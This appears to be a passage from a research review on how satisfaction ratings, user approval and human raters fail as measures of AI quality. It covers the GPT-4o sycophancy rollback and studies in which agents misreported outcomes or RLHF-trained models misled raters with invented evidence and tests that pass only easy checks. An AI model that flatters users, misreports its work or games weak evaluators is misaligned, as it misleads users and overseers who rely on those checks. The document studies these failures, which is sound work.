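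An experiment with agents that operate websites comes closer to isolating the effect of the evidence users see. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who wanted an agent to do things like order food or send an email on copies of real sites. In 800 runs that failed the official check, the simulated user at first thought the agent had done the task in 56% of runs, but in only 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Some of that 27% may not be mistakes, because the check also failed agents that had stopped at a draft when the user asked them to.

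### Ranking agents and choosing between two of them

The supervisor judge looks even better when its scores are averaged. The larger set covered 25 agents, built on models from six companies, with success rates from 28% to 87%. The judge's ranking of these agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by success rate. Bodhwani and colleagues call this ranking validity.

Among 211 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the agent with the lower success rate in 0.9%. Among the 87 pairs with smaller differences, it did so in 27, or 31%. Allowing for the fact that many pairs share a model, the interval for that 31% runs from 12% to 50%, so the judge might be little better than a coin toss on close pairs.

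A judge that makes many mistakes on single conversations can rank 25 agents so well because its scores are averaged over roughly 150 conversations per agent. Occasional harsh and generous scores largely cancel out, but a consistent preference for an agent's style does not. The judge's average score rose from 1.93 for the least successful agent to 5.00 for the most successful, so a 10-point difference in success corresponded to about half a point in the judge's score.

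The judge gave GPT-5.4 an average rating of 5.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 5.03, although their success rates were 77% and 84%. GPT-5.4 led by 0.6 points when it should have trailed by about 0.35 given their success rates, so its unearned advantage was nearly a point. An advantage of that size would rarely change the ranking of two agents with success rates of 30% and 80%, but it decides which of two strong agents ranks higher.

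The 0.94 correlation depends heavily on easy comparisons, as AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena does. Among the 11 best agents, the four LLM judges that Bodhwani and colleagues tried had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

Averaging the four judges' scores still misranked 27 of the 87 close pairs. As with Kohli's panel of nine models, the judges shared too many mistakes. Letting the judge decline to choose when the gap in scores was no larger than its sampling error lowered the error rate to 14.8%, but the judge then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

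Some of the judge's wrong choices may not matter much. The stronger agents' success rates have standard errors of about 3 points, so a 7-point lead might disappear with new tasks. But this uncertainty doesn't explain the judge's errors, because the judge scored the same conversations that determined the success rates. A judge that recognised every success would have ranked the agents as the database check did, even where they differed only by chance.

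Satisfaction ratings also work better as averages. Bodhwani and colleagues publish the shopper judge's average ratings for the 25 agents. These averages have a Spearman correlation of about 0.84 with success, even though the judge's AUC for single conversations was 0.49. The shopper judge chose the worse agent in 10.4% of the widely separated pairs, so it was clearly a poorer guide than the supervisor judge. But average satisfaction can often show which of two very different agents is better.

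### A correlation of 0.95 across types of request

*A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems to contradict *GAUGE*. Wang and colleagues sorted requests from real users into six types: factual questions, professional problems, help with text, advice, creative ideas and leisure. GPT-4 scored ten models' answers, and Wang and colleagues averaged the scores for each type. Separately, 420 people rated their general satisfaction with language models for each type. Across the six types, the average scores and the average satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.95.

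This correlation has only six data points, one for each type of request. Each point averages over many requests or people, which removes nearly all the variation between individual conversations and leaves the differences between types. Language models are better at some types of request than others, and the marks from both GPT-4 and the users seem to reflect this. Both gave lower marks for advice, creative ideas and leisure.

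A small calculation shows how much averaging can change a correlation. Suppose a benchmark score and a satisfaction rating each have a total variance of 1. Of this, 0.05 comes from the type of request and affects both in the same way. The other 0.95 varies between conversations of the same type and is unrelated in the two measures. For single conversations, the correlation is the shared part divided by the total:

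0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05

Now average each measure over 400 conversations of each type. The unrelated part shrinks by a factor of 400, while the shared part stays the same:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.95

So a correlation of 0.95 between averages is compatible with a correlation of 0.05 across single conversations. Inferring the second from the first is a mistake called the ecological fallacy. Wang and colleagues' averages support the claim that people are more satisfied with the types of request on which models score well, but they don't justify using one user's satisfaction to decide whether one answer was good.

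The result also includes no check of task success. GPT-4 scored the answers against a reference answer that it had usually written, and the 420 people were rating different answers. The 0.95 correlation is therefore between average satisfaction and the average of GPT-4's quality scores. With only six data points, its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99.

### Readers, customers and synthetic tasks

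The people in *GAUGE* read conversations they had not taken part in, and language models played the customers. A real customer might know more about whether the task succeeded, because someone who never receives a refund will eventually find out and may already suspect a problem when the chat ends.

Satisfaction ratings based on a transcript can differ a lot from the customer's own. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), a report from a company that sells this kind of analysis, had GPT-5.4 estimate satisfaction from 3,911 support conversations that customers of a fundraising platform had rated. The estimates correlated at 0.47 with the customers' ratings. One customer complained that a donation had gone through twice. The model estimated 4 out of 5, but the customer gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around". About 70% of the customers gave the top rating,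 which makes a high correlation harder to achieve, and human readers might have done better than GPT-5.4. Still, *GAUGE* is evidence about the impressions of outside readers, and real customers' ratings might track success more closely.

The synthetic tasks also produce some false failures. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations from their benchmark and found that the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented success in 12% of the retail conversations and 13% of the airline ones. Those customers ran on GPT-4.1, so the rates in *GAUGE* may differ.

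The success check can be wrong too. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page for the benchmark's predecessor, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictory rules. Sierra, which makes the benchmark, has since corrected tasks in the newer version, many of them after an audit by Amazon.

Random errors of this kind would weaken a real relationship between satisfaction and success, but they probably wouldn't hide a strong one. If successes and failures are about equally common and the check is wrong on one conversation in eight, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as roughly 0.38, still far above the observed interval's upper limit of 0.01. The check also contains real information, since random verdicts could not have given the supervisor judge an AUC of 0.73.

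### What satisfaction does measure

The raters in *GAUGE* followed their instructions to rate how it felt to be served, and they largely agreed. Their ratings are reasonable evidence of whether an agent comes across as clear, respectful and pleasant to deal with, at least to someone reading the conversation. Customers' own ratings are better evidence of what real customers experience. It is a mistake to use the *GAUGE* ratings to judge whether the agent did the task, because the raters had no way to check.

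Satisfaction ratings can also capture things that a success check misses. When Li and colleagues' website agents fully completed the original task for simulated users who had phrased the request in their own way, those users gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time. Some had added conditions that the official check did not cover. Others asked to review a draft before the agent sent anything, so an agent that stopped and waited did what they asked but failed the check.

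Bodhwani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both and not substituting one for the other. This matters most when developers train or tune an agent for approval, because the agent can then gain approval by sounding more successful than it is. Li and colleagues found a hint of this in runs that scored worse than the original request, excluding those in which the user had asked the agent to stop. Simulated users gave an average of 3.47 out of 5 when the agent's final message misreported the outcome, and 3.13 when it did not.

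## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a sign of a good answer

In April 2025, OpenAI gave user approval a bigger role in training GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI withdrew it within days, although users had apparently liked it in a trial.

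### How the update passed its tests

During this stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each one gets. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

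OpenAI then ran the new model through offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test material, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the new model.

Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the update "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

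The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew about the cause

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account, says with little hedging that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model therefore gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. The longer, more cautious account of 2 May gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified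 the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Training the same update with and without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models would test directly whether the signal made the model sycophantic. Neither account reports such a comparison or gives the weights of the signals, so the incident is weaker evidence about the effect of training on approval. It is good evidence that users' approval failed as a release test, because OpenAI knew what its tests had found and why it released the update.

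### Liking a reply and being served by it

The A/B test measured more or less whether users liked the replies, but OpenAI needed to know whether the replies helped them. In the customer-service study, readers could not see whether a task had succeeded. ChatGPT users know much more about their own lives, but they usually rate a reply before acting on it. Someone the model encourages to send an angry letter might press thumbs-up that evening and regret the letter a week later.

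The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the new reward signal taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, its approval rate would likely rise in the test too.

### An experiment with advice about conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how agreement affects people's ratings and judgment. In two of the three experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with Reddit. In the other experiment, people had an eight-turn conversation with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic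 version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past.

The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a 7-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
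| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants who received sycophantic replies were 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right than those in the non-sycophantic groups, and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. When people wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the letters in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more, and in the two experiments that did not vary the supposed source of the reply, they were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

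These participants rated the quality of a reply, which sounds closer to what a developer wants to know than whether they liked it. Asking users about quality instead would therefore not have removed the problem. Many participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", so they may have believed its advice was good.

The non-sycophantic AI in the live conversations was harsher than its name suggests. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had presumably behaved reasonably in their disputes. The live experiment shows that the AI's stance changed people's views, but it can't show which group's views ended up more accurate. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm to judgment, if one accepts Reddit's verdicts. Cheng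 and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 people talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Separately, Naveed and Fain tested how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after repeated pressure to accept a wrong answer.

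The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time under pressure, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. But people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, giving it an average rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model. Neither sycophantic version differed clearly from the ordinary model on satisfaction, respect or trust, even though both were less accurate, so these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy.

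The study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. The ratings and the accuracy figures also came from different tasks, so nobody knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. In a second study, 198 people each revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not clearly differ either.

### When approval becomes the target

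OpenAI called the thumbs signal "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That can be true of a model's ordinary answers but no longer true after the model is trained on the signal, because training changes which answers it gives. If some bad answers get high scores, training will make them more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model then scores answers while the language model trains. The aim is a high reward without moving too far from the original model, and the ideal solution is:

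new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. The reward model gives 1 to every answer that agrees and 0 to every answer that corrects the user. With these rewards fixed, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40% when β is 1, 65% when β is 2 and 93% when β is 4.

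With weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. As optimisation gets stronger, the highest rewards matter more, so the effect can reverse.

Suppose 20% of a system's answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. A reward model gives every correcting answer a score of 1, one in ten agreeing answers a 5, and the other agreeing answers a 0. Agreeing answers therefore average 0.5, less than correcting answers. If the system writes five answers and returns the one with the highest score, the share of agreeing answers falls to about 10%. If it writes 100, the share rises to 87%, because at least one agreeing answer will usually score 5. A developer who tested only with five answers would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

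Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement that comes from the people who compared the answers. The model must already endorse some false beliefs for this to happen, so one that almost never does will change little. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

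### Correcting a reward for length alone

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when developers correct a reward model for one bias, the model trained with it may learn to exploit another instead. They tested this with length bias. The AlpacaEval correction also addresses length, but it changes a score after the model has written its answers, while correcting a reward changes what the model learns to write.

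They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on prompts from a standard collection, with an open reward model scoring its answers. The corrected reward was:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, cutting 50 tokens from an answer is worth 4 points. Lamparth and colleagues trained four models with each of three values of λ.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
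|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the models also answered far fewer open questions correctly, and their stated confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. Anyone who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both effects and called the penalty a success.

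Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. This is plausible, but they did not directly test whether the trained models relied more on confidence to earn reward. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the length penalty unintentionally reduced accuracy than that the models came to rely on confidence instead of length. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covered only one language model and one reward model.

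The penalty had no clear effect on how often the models abandoned correct answers when challenged, but it might in other settings. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to Reddit posts whose authors Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, the answers that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward that favours short answers could therefore also favour agreement.

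A correction for length can also work across the whole dataset used to check it but fail among answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues tried a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval's questions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 for five reward models. Among answers to the same question, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The second result is the relevant one for a system that picks the best of 64 answers to a question, because the system compares only those 64.

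Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. The same corrected reward model, with the same test results, can improve one language model and harm another. Developers therefore have to use the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then examine the resulting answers, including features they did not try to correct. None of the 30 published studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out such a side effect.

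### What approval can tell a developer

Approval is still worth collecting, because users know whether a reply was confusing, rude or beside the point, and no factual benchmark measures that well. Participants may have had partly fair reasons for giving Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version low ratings. They gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so participants may have disliked how the model disagreed more than the fact that it disagreed. If so, a developer should fix the tone, and could use the ratings to help check whether the fix had worked.

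People can also be fairly specific about what they like. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A single thumbs-up would combine these two judgments.

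People do not always reward more flattery either. In a study described in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They recognised the more sycophantic replies as such, and in most conditions they found them less warm than moderately supportive ones. An exception was conflict in personal relationships, where warmth ratings rose again at the most extreme level. This is close to a use that OpenAI noted after the incident, when it said that people had begun to use ChatGPT much more for personal advice.

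### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have blocked the April update because of the testers' doubts. It also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.

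In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help if people come to regret bad advice or tire of flattery. But Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic AI, so measuring satisfaction by return visits could reward the same behaviour as counting thumbs-ups.

A test for sycophancy can also miss differences in degree. Naveed and Fain's mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated the user in 94.3% of responses on one benchmark, so a test of validation alone would have given them the same score. When given the same conflict from each party's side, the mild version told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 40.7% of cases, and the strong version did so in 62.7%.

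## Raters who could not check the answer

A thumbs-up, a satisfaction rating and a vote on Chatbot Arena all record whether somebody liked an answer. Asking raters whether the answer is correct instead helps only if they can tell. A rater may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, the time to look for it, or the document that would reveal it, and will usually give a verdict anyway.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

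In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge whether language models' answers were correct, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They chose two tasks for which they already had reliable answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The reference answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit.

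In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The raters were qualified and careful. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 programmers were students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues trained them, dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, and paid more for correct verdicts.

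For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
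|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the models were correct. With the general reward, accuracy on the reading task went from about 52% to about 50%. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up less accurate than chance.

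The raters didn't try less hard after the model was trained. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model's training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but afterwards the inventions were more convincing and the arguments contained fewer contradictions. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, the rater caught the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the errors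 in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that faults in the training explain much of this. The code for the reading task cut each passage to about 482 tokens. They estimate from GPT-4o's judgments that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't recognise a correct answer. Training under these conditions could teach the language model little except how to make its answers sound right.

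Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. They did not collect new human ratings or repeat the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long document.

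The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it weakens the evidence about raters much less. The raters had the whole passage and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. Even before the disputed training, they accepted more than 40% of wrong answers on the reading task and 30% of wrong programs.

### Confident wording and long lists of references

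When people can't check an answer, one cue they go by is how confident it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models respond either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

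The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas Hosking and colleagues found fewer, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their careful check was not fully independent, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

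A general bad impression had a similar effect. Some responses were answers to a different request, so they were irrelevant but should have been no less factual than the others. Workers reported more factual errors in these responses, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how such judgments go wrong. Three academics evaluated four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. They tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, sometimes even when the references were irrelevant or inaccessible. One evaluator criticised a clear and complete answer for being too brief. The evaluators often confused correctness with depth, even though they were asked about each separately.

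One prompt asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said the charter did not exist but then listed changes to it anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported the contradiction. All three gave another answer the same score, but one thought it was out of date, another thought it was incomplete, and the third thought it was off topic.

The study had only three evaluators, all from communication research, so it can't show how common these habits are. The evaluators also disagreed on many of the harder prompts, so relying on similar cues does not guarantee agreement.

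### How three raters can be wrong together

When raters agree because they rely on the same cue, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose three people judge 100 answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong. They can't check the facts, so they go by whether an answer sounds confident. Forty of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones sound confident. Each rater accepts a confident answer 90% of the time and a hesitant one 10% of the time.

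Following the cue gives the right verdict on 60 answers: the 40 that are confident and correct, and the 20 that are hesitant and wrong. All three raters follow it on 72.9% of the answers (0.9³), and all three go against it on 0.1%, so they are unanimous on 73 answers. About 29 of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. All three raters approve about 22 of the 50 wrong answers.

The table compares them with three raters who are individually just as accurate but make their mistakes independently.

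| | Raters who share a cue | Raters who err independently |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 58% | 58% |
| Two raters agree | 82% | 51% |
| All three agree | 73% | 27% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 60% | 72% |

The raters who share a cue agree far more often than independent raters, but their unanimous verdicts are less likely to be right. Adding more of them doesn't help much, because the accuracy of the majority verdict only approaches the cue's 60%. A majority of 101 independent raters would be right about 95% of the time.

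Wen and colleagues' programming raters show a similar pattern. Two raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but a single rater's verdict correlated at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct, and at 0.59 with whether it passed the two simplest tests. If we treat 0.63 as the reliability of a single rater, the average verdict of infinitely many such raters would correlate with correctness at 0.49 / √0.63, or about 0.62, and with passing the two simplest tests at 0.59 / √0.63, or about 0.74. A very large panel would therefore measure whether a program passes easy tests better than it would measure whether the program works.

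### Comparing experts, lay people and LLM judges

*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians with ChatGPT, shows how much agreement between raters can depend on the question. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each assessed physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to the same 70 questions about medicines.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found factual errors in the physician's answer | Found factual errors in the chatbot's answer |
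|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The evaluators agreed much more about preference (Krippendorff's alpha 0.943) than about factual errors (0.486). The beginner's verdicts would have been enough to establish which answers evaluators preferred, but not how often the chatbot was wrong, since the three estimates range from a third to more than half. Expertise doesn't fully explain the differences, because the advanced evaluator found fewer errors in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did.

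Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The raters didn't know which model had written which answer. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT-5 rated best on accuracy and completeness and lowest on potential harm. The lay people rated all three about equally well.

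The physicians rated accuracy, while the lay people rated how trustworthy the advice was and how easy it was to understand and act on. The lay people might have noticed some of the differences if Afolabi and colleagues had asked them about accuracy. The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, which may have lowered its score for completeness.

An older experiment comes closer to asking lay people about correctness. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 96 people answers written by doctors or by GPT-3. Participants called 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of its low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers, so they distinguished only slightly between the two kinds of GPT-3 answer. But the "low accuracy" label included answers that three of four physicians said were "maybe" accurate and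 the fourth said were accurate, so some of the 87% may have been reasonable.

LLM judges can have the same trouble as lay people. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's preferences with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, using 25 requests in each field. The judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, compared with about 80% for lay users. Guessing would give about 50%. Perhaps the judge and the lay users responded to the same visible features, though the study can't establish that.

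### What each remedy fixes

Experts have knowledge that other raters lack, but they still need time and evidence, and they have their own biases. In a further test by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them less accurate than the doctors' answers, while other physicians who didn't know the source rated the two about equally. Hiding the source is an easy way to guard against this bias. Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained raters with a financial incentive to be careful, but Wen and colleagues' raters had both the training and the incentive and still made many errors.

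More time helps when the evidence is available and the rater can understand it. It may well have helped on the reading task, where untimed readers had set the reference answers, but Wen and colleagues did not test whether their raters would improve with longer limits. Extra time would help the programmers only if they used it to write harder tests. More time with the answer would not help a patient who doesn't know the safe dose of a drug.

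A reference answer can make up for some of what a rater doesn't know, because the rater only has to compare two texts. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded a model's legal answers using the official answer and the relevant documents. They agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and according to the paper, these materials made reliable grading possible without specialised legal expertise. Such agreement is more reassuring than agreement between raters who judge by tone, but a mistake in the official answer would mislead both raters in the same way.

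References have been less dependable with LLM judges:

- In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish legal exam. It still gave higher scores than the examining committee and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee had noted. The two gave similar marks for style and language.
- *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that an LLM judge was more lenient than lawyers because it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right ones but not the same.
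- In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge agreed with medical experts at a kappa of 0.649. It relied more than they did on whether an answer's wording overlapped with the reference, and often missed errors of context.
- *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The researchers had deliberately swapped the references. In practice, a judge that overrules a faulty reference may occasionally be right.

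Raters are not always lenient, though. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* rejected 15% of the answers that people had accepted, and accepted only about 3% of those that people had rejected. Some of the rejected answers were factually sound but not specific enough.

Tools help with what they actually check. Wen and colleagues' raters could run every program, but their few tests missed errors that the benchmark's full set caught. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) used a language model to check medical calculations one step at a time. The model agreed with experts 78% to 98% of the time, depending on the step, while non-experts agreed with experts 67% to 91% of the time. Two experts agreed 85% to 96% of the time, so the model was a fairly good substitute for an expert on this task.

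That result may not carry over to another task or even another language. *HealMed* (2026) compared an LLM judge with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese.

### When lay raters are the right choice

Lay people can judge things they can see. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers agreed almost completely on whether a model had refused a request, so hiring specialists to spot refusals would waste money. The workers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 for refusals, compared with 0.64 for factual errors.

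Lay raters are better than experts for some claims, such as whether patients can understand an answer. A physician can guess, but the patient's own reaction is better evidence. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

Finding out whether errors mislead people also requires both experts and non-experts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five of ten experts raised concerns about plausible but incorrect statements that would mislead non-experts. Experts can identify such statements, but they can't show how often non-experts believe them. A hospital that wants to know how many patients would accept a wrong answer about their medicines needs pharmacists to decide which answers are wrong and patients to read them.

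## Two studies of false statements in which scoring errors distorted the comparison

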